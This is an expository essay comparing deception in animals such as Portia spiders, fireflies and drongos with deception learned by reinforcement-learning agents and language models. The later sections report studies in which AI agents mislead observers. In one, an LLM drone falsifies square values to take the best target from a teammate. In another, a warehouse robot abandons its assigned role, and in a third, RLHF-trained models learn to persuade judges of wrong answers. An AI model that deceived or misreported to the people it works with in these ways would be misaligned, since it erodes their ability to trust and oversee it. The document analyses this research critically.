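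Researchers could test for lasting learning by letting the same *Portia* hunt an unfamiliar species twice, several days apart. If it remembered the successful signal, it should use that signal sooner on the second hunt than a *Portia* whose first hunt was for a different species. The comparison is needed because a spider might improve simply by growing older or getting used to the laboratory. Cross and colleagues say that very little research on *Portia* has examined practice or prior experience. Most experiments have deliberately used spiders new to the problem, which is a good way to test inborn ability but reveals little about what a spider retains.

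Lasting learning is at least plausible. *Phidippus princeps*, another jumping spider, can learn over repeated trials to find prey by colour. *Portia* can remember a scene during a hunt. In one experiment, spiders of an African species saw prey from a tower and then took a detour that hid the prey from view. They were less likely to complete the detour if the number of prey had changed, for example from one to two, when they next saw them. Cross and colleagues infer that the spiders were comparing the new scene with one they had seen up to 21 minutes earlier, which is longer than the roughly 18-minute hunt described above. The experiment doesn't show that *Portia* remembers which signal worked on which prey.

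*Portia*'s behaviour may be flexible despite the lack of evidence for lasting learning. Cross and colleagues regard the behaviour in these experiments as innate because the spiders needed no training, but they call it a common fallacy to equate "innate" with "inflexible". A spider can inherit particular signals, and it can also inherit a method for producing new ones. This limits Courtland's rule of thumb, which identifies adaptations by their uniformity across a species. The same inherited way of searching might lead two *Portia* to use different signals.

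In *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017) use a stricter definition of "flexible", under which experience can change the rules that govern a behaviour throughout an animal's life. If *Portia* always repeats whatever attracts the prey, its signals change but its rule does not, so its behaviour would be responsive but not flexible in this sense. The available evidence fits both descriptions. Mikhalevich and colleagues also point out that a simple mechanism can often explain flexible behaviour as well as a complex one can, so varied signals alone are weak evidence that *Portia* understands what its prey believes.

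### Trying a solution in thought

The philosopher Daniel Dennett divided creatures by how they solve problems. *Darwinian* creatures rely on inborn solutions produced by natural selection. *Skinnerian* creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try actions and repeat those with good results. *Popperian* creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, can imagine possible actions and discard the bad ones before acting. *Gregorian* creatures also use tools for thinking, above all language. The boundaries are not sharp, and one animal can solve different problems in different ways.

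Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is Popperian, mainly because it plans routes. In the experiment they describe in most detail, a spider stood on a tower from which it could see two boxes, one containing lures made from dead prey spiders and the other pieces of leaf. A separate walkway led to each box. To reach the right walkway, the spider had to climb down and move away from the prey. Once it had left the tower, the researchers emptied both boxes so that it couldn't navigate by the sight of the prey. Of 266 spiders, 251 (94%) chose the correct walkway, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Each spider took the test only once and had no experience of the apparatus.

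This is strong evidence that *Portia* can choose a route before taking it, but not that it can predict how a resident will react to a signal it hasn't sent. In the 1993 hunt, *Portia* sent varied signals for ten minutes before it found a useful one, which looks Skinnerian. Its preprogrammed signals are Darwinian. A hunt for a spitting spider may therefore combine an inborn signal with a planned detour, and may also include trial and error.

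This difference may reflect what *Portia* can observe. It can see the branches it will have to walk along, but not how a particular resident will interpret a vibration. Sending a signal and watching the result may be the easiest way for it to find out.

### Fireflies that answer another species' courtship

Predatory females of the firefly genus *Photuris* lure prey with a set of ready-made flash responses. A courting male firefly flashes in a pattern typical of his species, and a female of that species answers with a flash after a characteristic delay. A *Photuris* female imitates the answer of another species' female, then eats the male when he arrives.

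*Aggressive Mimicry in Photuris Fireflies* (Lloyd, 1975) reported that females of *Photuris versicolor* prey on several species and adjust their answers to the male's flash pattern. A female therefore uses the male's own signal to select her false one. Lloyd found that females seldom answered more than ten males without catching one. If "seldom" means about one time in ten, and each male is equally likely to be caught, the success rate is about one in five. By comparison, a success rate of one in ten would leave a female without a catch after ten males 35% of the time. A female can do well with a success rate of one in five because she loses little by giving a false answer and a single male is a meal.

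Another experiment gives some evidence that the ability is inborn. Nelson, Carlson and Copeland (1975), in *Mating-induced behavioural switch in female fireflies*, reported that virgin females responded to males of their own species, but after mating they began to answer the flashes of prey species. A change triggered by mating is more likely to come from the female's physiology than from practice at hunting. This doesn't rule out some improvement with experience. The strongest test of whether the ability is inborn would be to raise females where they never see another species flash, then show them artificial male patterns.

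If the answers are inborn, a *Photuris* female resembles a Darwinian creature with several solutions and a rule for choosing among them. Mikhalevich and colleagues note that an animal with half a dozen rigid behaviours is more versatile than one with fewer, even if experience changes none of them. The female would be limited to the answers she inherits, so a male whose species expects a different answer should be safe from her, at least until selection adds it.

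### Drongos that borrow alarm calls

The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, has a much larger set of signals and probably learns many of them. Drongos often give true alarm calls when a predator approaches, and other animals benefit by fleeing. But when one of these animals has found food, a drongo may give a false alarm call, then take the food the animal drops as it runs for cover.

Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, followed 64 wild drongos in the Kalahari and recorded 688 attempts to steal food. The drongos used 51 types of false alarm call, 45 of them copied from other species, and individual birds used between 9 and 32 types. Stolen food makes up about 23% of what these drongos eat, though this figure doesn't measure how often a given call works.

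Drongos often changed their call when they tried to rob the same species again, and were more likely to do so after a failed attempt. To test whether changing the call helps, the researchers played alarm calls to pied babblers, birds that drongos often rob. The babblers responded less when they heard the same call repeatedly, but kept responding when the call changed. A drongo with many calls can therefore keep deceiving animals that would respond less to a single repeated call.

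Drongos probably learn the calls they copy, because songbirds generally learn much of what they sing and individual drongos have such different repertoires. But differences between adults are indirect evidence. A researcher would have to raise drongos near different species, or with recordings of them, to show where each call came from. Even if drongos learn every copied call, they might inherit the tendency to switch calls when one fails.

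Switching also doesn't prove that a drongo knows what its target believes. The drongo could just be noticing that the target has stopped fleeing and trying something else, as *Portia* does when a signal gets no useful response. But *Portia* is looking for a signal that works on an unfamiliar resident, while the drongo needs to replace one that its target may have learned to ignore.

### When searching is worth the risk

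An inborn signal has an advantage against prey that a species meets regularly, because selection can improve it over many generations and a hunter can use it on the first encounter. Trial and error lets a hunter deceive prey it has no inborn signal for, but every unsuitable signal takes time and may frighten the prey away or provoke an attack. This is an inference from the cases above, because none of the experiments gave the same animal a choice between the two methods and measured the time and risk each involved.

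Hunting is dangerous for *Portia*. Singapore Biodiversity Online's *Portia labiata (Thorell, 1887)* reports that these spiders often have missing legs or palps in nature, and that their intended prey sometimes kill them. A large resident spider may also respond to a lure by rushing at *Portia*, which then has to dodge.

A simple calculation shows how danger affects the value of searching. Let p be the chance that an untested signal gets a useful response, and r the chance that it ends the hunt through escape or attack. If these chances stay the same from one signal to the next, *Portia* finds a useful signal before the hunt ends with probability p/(p + r), and tries 1/(p + r) signals on average. With p at 10%, for illustration, the results are:

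| Chance that each signal ends the hunt | Chance of finding a useful signal first | Average number of signals tried |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 9.1 |
| 5% | 67% | 6.7 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0 |

Now suppose *Portia* has an inborn opening signal for the most dangerous prey in the table. The signal works 60% of the time, ends the hunt 10% of the time and otherwise has no effect. If *Portia* searches only when this signal has no effect, its chance of finding a useful signal rises from 50% to 60% + (30% × 50%), or 75%. The search still adds 15 percentage points, which may be why *Portia* combines the two methods.

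The Philippine spiders fit this account because the population that lives with spitting spiders has special tactics for them, and the population with more varied prey searches more for signals. But both observations come from the same pair of sites. A stronger test would compare many populations, measuring how often each meets a given prey, whether laboratory-raised spiders have a ready signal for it, and how long they search for one if they don't.

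## What does an agent learn when it is rewarded for deceiving?

*Portia* repeats a signal that has just worked, but nobody has shown that it remembers the signal on its next hunt. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives a number as its reward, and makes a lasting change to its policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Many methods estimate a *Q-value* for each action in each situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect from then on if it takes that action.

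A designer can add a term to the agent's objective that rewards misleading an observer, so the agent only has to learn which signals mislead. Alternatively, the designer can reward only winning, in which case the agent deceives only if it discovers that deception helps it win. The survey *AI Deception* makes a similar distinction, listing "deceptive reinforcement learning" separately from deception that emerges from flawed training incentives.

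### Hiding a destination

Liu and colleagues wanted an agent to reach its destination while an observer stayed unsure where it was going. Their example is a driver in Paris with three possible destinations. The agent first learns Q-values for each destination separately, as if it were honestly trying to get there. On the real journey, it evaluates each possible step in three stages:

1. For each destination i, it adds up how far its steps so far, including the one under consideration, fall short of the best available steps: Δᵢ = Σ (Qᵢ of the step taken − highest Qᵢ available)
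2. It converts these totals into the beliefs of an observer who expects efficient travel. If all destinations were equally likely at first, P(i) = exp(Δᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Δⱼ).
3. It measures the observer's uncertainty by the entropy, H = −Σ P(i) log₂ P(i), and prefers the step that makes H highest.

Suppose the agent is on open ground, with the real destination far to the east and a decoy equally far to the north. Travelling one unit costs 1. A first step in each direction gives:

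| Step | Wasted distance, real destination | Wasted distance, decoy | Belief in real destination | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| North-east | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| North | 1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

The agent goes north-east. A step north would point the observer to the wrong destination, but its entropy is no higher than that of the honest step east, because the observer would be equally certain either way. The method therefore hides the true destination without favouring any particular false one.

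Two further rules keep the agent from wandering. It considers only steps that make progress towards the real destination, and it ignores a decoy when a step would lead away from it. Without the second rule, the agent zigzagged as it tried to keep every destination plausible.

In what Liu and colleagues call deceptive reinforcement learning, the agent learns honest routes from ordinary rewards, and a rule written by the researchers combines them. The agent is never rewarded for deceiving. The researchers considered adding a weighted deception score to the reward, but thought the weight would be hard to set because the reward and the score have different magnitudes. They also noted that the result would be optimal only if the designer's model of the observer were correct.

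A second rule trades progress against irrationality, meaning steps that make little sense for any destination. It hid the destination better, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the honest route.

Liu and colleagues tested these rules on path-planning maps and in the game Pacman. They scored each path by subtracting an automated observer's belief in the real destination from its belief in the most likely decoy, averaged over the journey. A positive score means the observer was mostly wrong. The honest agent scored −0.24, the ambiguous one −0.16, and the most irrational one −0.009. All three deceptive agents differed significantly from the honest one, but even the best only got the observer to believe in the real destination and the most likely decoy about equally. The ambiguous agent more often made the observer less sure of the real destination than it made a decoy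 seem most likely.

The researchers then showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, people did little better than guessing. With three possible destinations, they were slightly more accurate about ambiguous paths than honest ones after three-quarters of the path, but the difference was less than three percentage points and the researchers attribute it mostly to noise. The deceptive paths worked better with five destinations. The warning also made people misread the honest agent early on, presumably because they took its direct movement for a feint and so dismissed information they would otherwise have used.

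### Learning on the deceptive route

On the path-planning maps, Liu and colleagues calculated the Q-values for every position from the complete map. A *model-free* agent has no such knowledge and has to learn from the places it visits. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that the ambiguity method works badly for such an agent. Each part of the agent practises going straight to one destination, so it learns accurate Q-values along the direct route. The ambiguous path runs between these direct routes, where the agent has little experience and its Q-values are poor estimates. Wagner and Arkin's hider had a similar problem when it practised honest trips past the markers and then had to make false ones.

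Lewis and Miller let the agent practise deceptive journeys. It has one learner for each possible destination, and at each step every learner proposes a move. The agent discards moves that make too little progress towards the real destination and favours the most ambiguous of the rest. Every learner then updates its estimates from the result, even if another learner proposed the move. The choice is fairly random at first, because learners whose early estimates happen to be large would otherwise dominate. It becomes less random as the estimates improve.

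This agent's paths averaged 1.1 times the length of the shortest route, compared with 1.6 times for the model-free agent that practised honest routes. This agent was also about as deceptive as a version that computed its Q-values from the full map. Lewis and Miller allowed 2.4 million training steps with three destinations and 3 million with five. Their agent settled on a stable path after about 70% of those steps, while the agent that practised honest routes had not settled by the end.

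These tests used an observer that only watched. In a second experiment, a simulated pirate guessed the agent's destination and tried to get there first. In the version played on a grid, it caught the agents at these rates:

| Agent | Caught |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous, practised deceptive routes | 54.0% |
| Ambiguous, computed from the full map | 57.1% |
| Honest | 64.5% |
| Ambiguous, practised honest routes | 79.5% |

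The best agent was caught about one-sixth less often than the honest agent, but the worst was caught more often. The worst agent's paths were neither deceptive nor efficient, so the pirate could overtake it even after a wrong first guess.

Deception could also backfire for the well-trained agent. Sometimes a detour lowered the pirate's confidence in the real destination without changing its best guess, so the agent lost time and the pirate kept going the right way. In other cases, the pirate switched to a decoy that lay on its way to the real destination. Wagner and Arkin had responded to a version of this problem by no longer counting differences in belief that wouldn't change the seeker's search. Lewis and Miller's agent doesn't take the pirate's position into account, so it can't tell which false beliefs would send the pirate off course.

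### Deception as part of the reward

In *Deceptive Path Planning via Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Networks*, Fatemi, Suttle and Sadler (2024) rewarded deception directly. They trained one policy to exaggerate towards a decoy and another to be ambiguous. The exaggerating policy earns a bonus at each new position equal to the observer's belief in the decoy minus its belief in the real destination. Both policies earn 1 point for arriving and lose 1 for exceeding a time limit.

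An agent can easily learn from such a reward to mislead the observer forever instead of arriving. Twenty positions with a bonus of 0.5 add up to 10 points, ten times the reward for arriving. Fatemi and colleagues therefore cancel all the bonuses if the agent doesn't arrive in time. They also give no bonus for returning to an earlier position, because that would reward going in circles.

The ambiguity bonus needed redesigning as well. An existing formula based on the observer's beliefs gave too weak a signal far from the destinations, and training went badly. They replaced it with a formula that uses only distances:

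bonus = 1 − |distance to decoy − distance to real destination| / distance between the two

If the destinations are 6 units apart and the agent is 10 from one and 7 from the other, the bonus is 0.5. The bonus is 1 wherever the agent is equally far from both. The reward can therefore guide the agent long before it gets close to either.

The policies are *graph neural networks*, which represent a map as points joined by paths and combine information from neighbouring points. The same network can process a map of any size. The agent sees the points within a few steps of its position. For each point, it receives the distances to the real destination and the decoy, whether it has visited that point, and how much time remains. Training used 98,304 journeys on six small maps, with random starting points, destinations and time limits.

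Fatemi and colleagues then used the policies on new and larger maps without further training. In the examples they show, the exaggerating policy always passed the decoy before going to the real destination, and the ambiguous one didn't commit to either for much of the way. Giving the agent more time made its paths more deceptive, so a user can adjust the amount of deception without retraining. The policies also worked in a simulated forest, where the agent moved between irregularly placed trees. When the researchers replaced the decoy partway through a journey, the exaggerating policy sometimes turned towards the new one, producing an S-shaped path.

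The examples show that the policies can deceive on new maps but not how often they do. Fatemi and colleagues chose the starting points and destinations by hand to show the deception at its best, and they report no success rate for the new maps. They also did not have an observer guess where the agent was going. The ambiguous policy sometimes added small wiggles to its path to use up its time, which may earn more reward without confusing anyone.

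Learned deception has also worked on physical vehicles. Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) report in *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* that an agent observed only occasionally completed its own task in all 100 runs with a boat and 97 of 100 with a drone. These figures don't measure how often the observer was deceived.

### A game with hidden roles

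*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) compares agents rewarded only for winning a game with agents also rewarded for deceiving in it. Four blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier must find and kill him. One green soldier collects wood and is unaffected by what happens to the general. Red can see which team a nearby soldier belongs to, but blue and green can't. The soldiers can communicate only through their actions, so red's false signals are movements and shots that make it look like a soldier from another team.

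In one group, all agents received only the game's ordinary rewards. In the other, red also received a bonus for each action that should make the others less likely to think it was red. The bonus was −log ρ, where ρ is the probability that red would take the action divided by the probability the observer assigned to seeing it.

For example, suppose a blue soldier thinks another player is red with probability 0.2, green with probability 0.2 and blue with probability 0.6. In the current situation, a red player would shoot 60% of the time, a green player 20% and a blue player 10%. The soldier therefore expects a shot with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22. A shot has a ρ of 0.6/0.22, or 2.7, which raises the soldier's belief that the player is red from 0.2 to 0.55 and gives a bonus of −1.0. If the red player instead takes an action that red players take 10% of the time, green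 players 40% and blue players 30%, ρ is 0.36, the belief falls from 0.2 to 0.07, and the bonus is +1.0.

To estimate the bonus, each agent learns to predict what the others expect it to do. An action that would expose red in full view may therefore leave red's bonus unchanged if no other agent can tell what the action means. For example, if blue doesn't know that the general is standing behind a tree, it can't tell that red is shooting at him.

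With the bonus, red became much better at choosing misleading actions. At the end of training, blue assigned the players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when red had the bonus and 0.707 when it didn't. Aitchison and colleagues calculate that blue could have scored 0.659 using only its own role and the number of players on each team, and conclude that deceptive red left blue worse off than if it had seen nothing. But the 95% intervals are ±0.08 and ±0.07 respectively, so they overlap, and both include 0.659. It is plausible that blue did worse than this baseline, but four training runs per group are too few to establish it.

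The effect on winning was small. Red's average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where a win is worth 10 and a loss −10. If no game ended in a timeout, Red would have won about 14% of games instead of 6%. The improvement was statistically significant but appeared only at the end of training. Blue learned more slowly against deceptive opponents but ended up doing equally well.

Without the bonus, red did not learn to deceive. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may be worth less to red than they expected, or that an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to learn. Red's higher score with the bonus is some evidence for the second explanation, since it shows that red could gain from behaving differently but hadn't learned how.

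Long deceptions are hard to find by chance. An agent that picks the right action a fifth of the time will complete a three-action deception about once in 125 attempts, and an eight-action deception about once in 390,000. A reward for winning comes only after the whole sequence has worked, but the agent gets the bonus for each misleading action. The Lausanne robots also had no reward for deceiving, but their search was much easier because they could conceal food by changing when a single light was on.

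Green, however, which had no enemies at the start, became increasingly deceptive without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, which made blue hostile to anyone who looked green, so the real green soldier did better by looking like something else. They didn't test this. If they are right, green learned to deceive for a reason the designers had neither rewarded nor foreseen.

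### Working out a lie in advance

An agent rewarded only for winning can also find a deception without trying it first, if it has a model of the agent it deceives. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer and a seller who meet once. The buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. The seller watches, infers which fruit the buyer prefers, and sets prices for a second sale. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. The buyer's payoff is the value of what it eats minus the distance and the price, with nothing added for misleading the seller.

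Suppose the orange is worth 9.5 to the buyer and the apple 0.5, and the orange is 9 steps away and the apple 1. Suppose also that the buyer always picks the better option, although in Alon and colleagues' model it sometimes picks the worse one. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller infers that the orange must be worth at least 9 and charges 9 for it, so the buyer gains another 0.5, for a total of 1.

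A buyer that can predict the seller's reasoning eats the apple instead and loses 0.5. The seller can infer only that the apple is worth more than 1, so the best price for each fruit is 5. The buyer then buys the orange for 5 and gains 4.5, for a net gain of 4. Its first choice is a false signal, which it sent without being told to and without practice.

The researchers next made the seller sceptical by giving it a model of this deceptive buyer. When one fruit is very close, the deceptive buyer always chooses it, so the sceptical seller ignores that choice. Choosing the distant fruit becomes stronger evidence that the buyer values it. If the orange is 7 steps away, a naive buyer walks to it when it is worth more than 7, but in the simplified version a deceptive buyer does so only when it is worth more than 8. The sceptical seller can therefore charge 8.

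Scepticism costs the seller money if the buyer is in fact naive. A naive buyer that values the orange at 7.5 would have paid 7 for it. If the seller suspects deception and charges 8, the buyer buys the apple for 2 instead, and the seller earns 5 less.

A still more sophisticated buyer, which knew it was facing a sceptical seller, could deceive the seller only slightly and in a few layouts. Alon and colleagues conclude that the benefit of deeper reasoning about others may level off, at least in games like this one. But the amount of computation keeps growing. If an agent considers three possible models of its partner at each level, three levels require solving 3³, or 27, planning problems, and each further level triples the number.

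The buyer's reasoning resembles what Dennett called Popperian, since it tests its signal in thought. But Alon and colleagues specified the form of the buyer's model of the seller, including how the seller draws inferences and sets prices. If the seller had reasoned differently, the planned deception could have failed, and the buyer would have had no chance to correct it because the two met only once.

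### Attempts, feedback and a suitable mark

An agent needs many attempts to learn to deceive from reward. Aitchison and colleagues trained the agents in each of their eight runs for 300 million interactions, over five days on four graphics processors. Even then, an agent learns little if it always loses. One team sometimes became so dominant that the others stopped improving, so the researchers removed a player from a random team at the start of half the training games. They also built a voting system for expelling players, but left it out because the agents never learned to use it effectively.

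Learning also requires feedback on whether the mark was fooled. In the hidden-role game, the agents learned to predict what others thought of them by comparing their predictions with the others' actual estimates, which a real opponent would not share. Fatemi and colleagues' agents got their feedback from formulas, so they learned to satisfy those formulas whether or not a real observer would have been misled. A reward for winning avoids this problem because a deception that doesn't change the mark's behaviour earns nothing, but such a reward may come too rarely to learn from.

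The observer an agent learns to deceive in training also has to resemble the one it will meet later. Liu and colleagues' methods assume an observer who compares routes for efficiency, and Lewis and Miller acknowledge that their observer never suspects deception. Aitchison and colleagues' hidden-role game comes closest to testing learned deception on unfamiliar observers. They evaluated each set of agents against opponents from all eight training runs, including the seven it had not taken part in. Red's small advantage therefore extended to soldiers it had not trained with, although all of them had learned the same game by the same method.

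### Do learned signals reach further?

The best support for the claim that learning extends a deceiver's scope comes from Fatemi and colleagues' tests on new maps. Earlier learned policies, including Lewis and Miller's, were specific to the problem they were trained on and had to be retrained for each new map. Fatemi and colleagues trained two policies on six small maps, and these could also handle larger maps and a forest, at least in selected examples.

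Those policies produced new routes but no new kinds of deception. The researchers had chosen exaggeration and ambiguity in advance and written a reward for each, just as Dragan and colleagues had chosen what their program should optimise. The agent learned only how to carry out each kind of deception in a given place.

Masters and Sardina's planner can also produce a deceptive path on a map it has never seen, without any training, but it needs the complete map. Fatemi and colleagues present their agent as needing only a local view, but on the grid maps it also received the length of the shortest route to each destination, which normally takes a complete map to calculate. In the forest, it received only straight-line distances and detected the trees as it went. The forest is therefore the clearest case where the learned policy could work and the planner couldn't.

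## Where do language models get their deceptive statements?

Fatemi and colleagues' agents could mislead an observer only by the way they moved. A large language model starts with many more ways to mislead. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, a stage called *pretraining*. After this stage, the model can already produce more false statements than any designer could list, even if nobody has asked it to deceive. The developers then adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people like.

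Language models therefore fit neither of Wagner and Arkin's routes. No programmer wrote their false statements, and the models didn't discover them by trying to fool anyone. They still need an occasion to deceive and a way of choosing what to say. These can come from an assigned role, a conflict of interest or a reward.

### False statements come with the language

A language model can compose false statements without having read a single lie, because the same words and grammar can form both true and false statements. Suppose a suspect has to say which of ten rooms they were in, which of five jobs they were doing and which of five people they were with. There are 250 possible answers, and at most one is true. A model that can compose the true answer can also compose the other 249.

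*Portia* can pluck a web in over a thousand ways, but many of them may mean nothing to the resident spider. A listener would understand any of the 249 false alibis, so the model's difficulty is choosing one that the listener will believe. Its training text includes detective stories, court reports and advertisements, which contain false statements. The stories and court reports often also describe how people reacted to those statements, so a model that has learned to continue such texts has some basis for predicting which alibi a listener will believe.

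A researcher could separate these two contributions by pretraining two models on text that differs only in whether it includes accounts of deception. If ordinary language is enough to supply the signals, both models should be able to make false statements when a game rewards doing so. The model trained without accounts of deception might make less believable false statements, or fail to make them when they would help. The experiment would be expensive, and the accounts would be hard to remove because so much fiction, history and news involves deception.

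Giving a language model an ordinary job, such as writing advertising copy, can be enough to make it produce a conventional falsehood. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of three language-model agents that turned a phone's specifications into an advertisement. The first agent, acting as an engineer, wrote a report that kept the phone's limitations, including a possible loss of quality at 10x digital zoom. The second, assigned to write appealing copy, promised 10x zoom with no loss of quality and left out a warning about pools and seawater. The third, acting as a product manager, polished the text and kept the false promise.

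The false promise sounds like many real advertisements, so the training text is a plausible source. But this is a single example, which the researchers picked to illustrate a problem, and the request for appealing copy may have mattered more than any particular advertisement in that text.

### A role that calls for deception

In the game Among Us, most players are crewmates who do tasks around a map. One or more are secretly impostors who try to kill the crewmates without getting caught. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss whom they suspect and vote on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor, and the impostors win once there are as many of them as remaining crewmates.

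In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) had copies of the language model Llama 3.2 play a text-only version of *Among Us*. They ran 1,100 games, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with four to eight players per game. Every player received its role, its objective, the rules and a description of what it could see. At meetings, the surviving players spoke in three rounds and then voted. The role gave impostors an occasion to deceive, but they had to come up with their own statements.

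The researchers used another language model, Gemini, to sort the statements by type:

| Type | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal language that misleads while remaining technically true | 91.2% |
| Falsification | A statement the speaker knows to be false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaving out relevant facts without saying anything false | 0.7% |
| Unclassified | Missing or uninterpretable text | 6.0% |

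Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents preferred ambiguity to outright lies. But their list of deception types has no category for honest statements, and they applied it to crewmates as well as impostors. One of their examples of equivocation is a player's statement that they were near Storage but "didn't really see what happened". This could come from an impostor hiding a murder or a crewmate telling the truth. The 91.2% therefore describes which kind of deception the statements most resembled, not how often the players deceived each other. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no murders to hide, so a lot of it may be this model's usual phrasing.

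A second analysis may explain why outright lies were rare. The researchers sorted statements by what the speaker was doing with them, and labelled 98% as *directives*, such as a proposal to check a certain room. Only 1.7% of impostors' statements were assertions of fact, compared with 0.5% for crewmates. A proposal can be misleading, but it can't be false the way an alibi can, so if these figures are right, the impostors hardly ever said anything that could have been a lie.

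The figures are uncertain, though, because Gemini's labels were unstable. When the researchers ran it three times on all 34,882 statements, it gave the same label every time for only 40.9% of them. For each of the other statements, at least one of the three labels was not "directive", so about a fifth or more of all the labels were not directives. Taking the most common label for each statement could still give a total of 98% directives, but this would hide many statements that Gemini sometimes labeled as assertions.

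None of the types of deception predicted who won. An additional equivocal statement left the odds of winning unchanged. An additional falsification multiplied them by 0.82, but this could easily have been due to chance. The number of discussions also made almost no difference. The impostors won most games, especially when there were several of them, so deception may have had little room to improve their odds.

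Equivocation increased with the number of players ejected (correlation 0.57). Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors becoming more evasive as suspicion grew. A simpler explanation is that games with more ejections contain more statements of every type, since each ejection follows a meeting and a meeting of six players produces up to 18 statements. One could check this by comparing the share of evasive statements at early and late meetings.

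Winning is also a crude measure of whether a statement worked, because an impostor can talk its way out of one vote and still lose the game when another impostor gets caught. The simulator recorded every statement and vote, so researchers could estimate the reliability of false alibis directly by measuring how often they reduced the votes against the speaker, compared with honest answers or silence.

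### A conflict of interest over four targets

An agent may also find an opportunity to deceive in a task that has no role for a deceiver. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, two simulated drones explored a grid whose squares were worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sent a list of four target squares to Agent 1, which could see the whole map. Agent 1 passed the list and the squares' values to Agent 2, which had no other source of information. Agent 2 then chose a square, and Agent 1 chose from the remaining three.

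Agent 1 gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, or 56%. It did so in all eight runs, with rates from 37.5% to 75%. The researchers print one run of four rounds in detail. In each round, Agent 1 misreported exactly two values, those of the best and second-best squares:

| Round | Best square: true value | Best square: reported value | Second-best square: true value | Second-best square: reported value |
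|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

Agent 2 chose the second-best square every time and left the best one for Agent 1, so Agent 1 scored 8 points and Agent 2 scored 4. If Agent 1 had been honest and Agent 2 had always taken the best square, their scores would have been reversed, and the team's total would still have been 12.

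The researchers told each drone to maximise the team's score first and its own score second. In this run, the false reports doubled Agent 1's score without lowering the team's. An agent that pursued both aims perfectly, and had no separate rule about honesty, would have sent reports like these. The experiment can therefore show that a model works out an advantageous lie that no designer gave it, but it doesn't show a model putting its own interests above its instructions.

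Huang and colleagues describe these objectives but don't print Agent 1's prompt. If they mentioned in the prompt that Agent 1 could alter the values, they supplied part of the idea as well as the motive. If they told Agent 1 to pass the values on accurately, the result would be more striking, because the agent would have disobeyed them to improve its score.

They interpret the small changes, mostly from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2, as a way to influence Agent 2 while remaining credible. A simpler explanation for the size of the upward changes is that Agent 1 has to report a 2, the top of the scale, to make a square worth 1 look like the best. Agent 1 had more freedom when it lowered the value of the best square, and in the printed run it made two small changes and two larger ones. Agent 2 couldn't check the values before choosing, so a larger change carried little risk.

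Agent 1 may just have been bad at copying numbers, though purely random errors are unlikely to explain its reports. If it had reported random values, Agent 2 would have chosen the second-best square about one time in four, and in all four rounds about one time in 256. Even if the researchers printed the most convincing of their eight runs, the chance of finding one like it would be only about 3%. But language models don't make purely random mistakes, and in rounds 2 and 3, Agent 1's report is exactly what accidentally swapping two entries would produce.

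A better test would be to let Agent 1 choose first. It could then take the best square without misleading anyone, so strategic false reports should disappear while copying errors should continue. Removing Agent 1's individual score would test the same thing. Huang and colleagues describe neither control.

A conflict of interest also doesn't affect every model in the same way. In another experiment from the same paper, a packing robot in a simulated warehouse lost points whenever it was idle, which gave it an incentive to take over another robot's job. Gemini 2.5 Flash abandoned its assigned role in 9 of 10 runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did. This behaviour wasn't deception, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Both models had the same incentive, so something in how their developers built or trained them must explain the difference.

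### Training on human approval

Developers often adjust a pretrained model by asking people to judge its answers and rewarding it for the ones they prefer. This method, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, rewards correct answers only to the extent that people recognise them as correct.

Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems it receives, and the judges accept 95% of its correct answers. They also accept 20% of wrong answers that look wrong and 60% of wrong answers that come with a persuasive argument. On problems the model can solve, a correct answer earns the most. On the others, it earns three times as much by being persuasive. If training teaches it to do this, the results change as follows:

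| | Plainly wrong answers | Persuasive wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 60% |
| Answers the judges accept | 65% | 81% |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 12% | 30% |

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that training a language model on human approval did not make it more accurate on reading questions and programming problems. After the training, people with limited time to check the model's answers approved of them more, but judged less accurately whether they were correct.

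Deception can arise in this process without anyone intending it. A persuasive wrong answer is at first only a mistake. If training then makes such answers more common because judges accept them, they become deceptive signals, and the model benefits through a higher reward. The model could already write persuasive prose after pretraining, and training on the reward led it to do so when it didn't know the answer.

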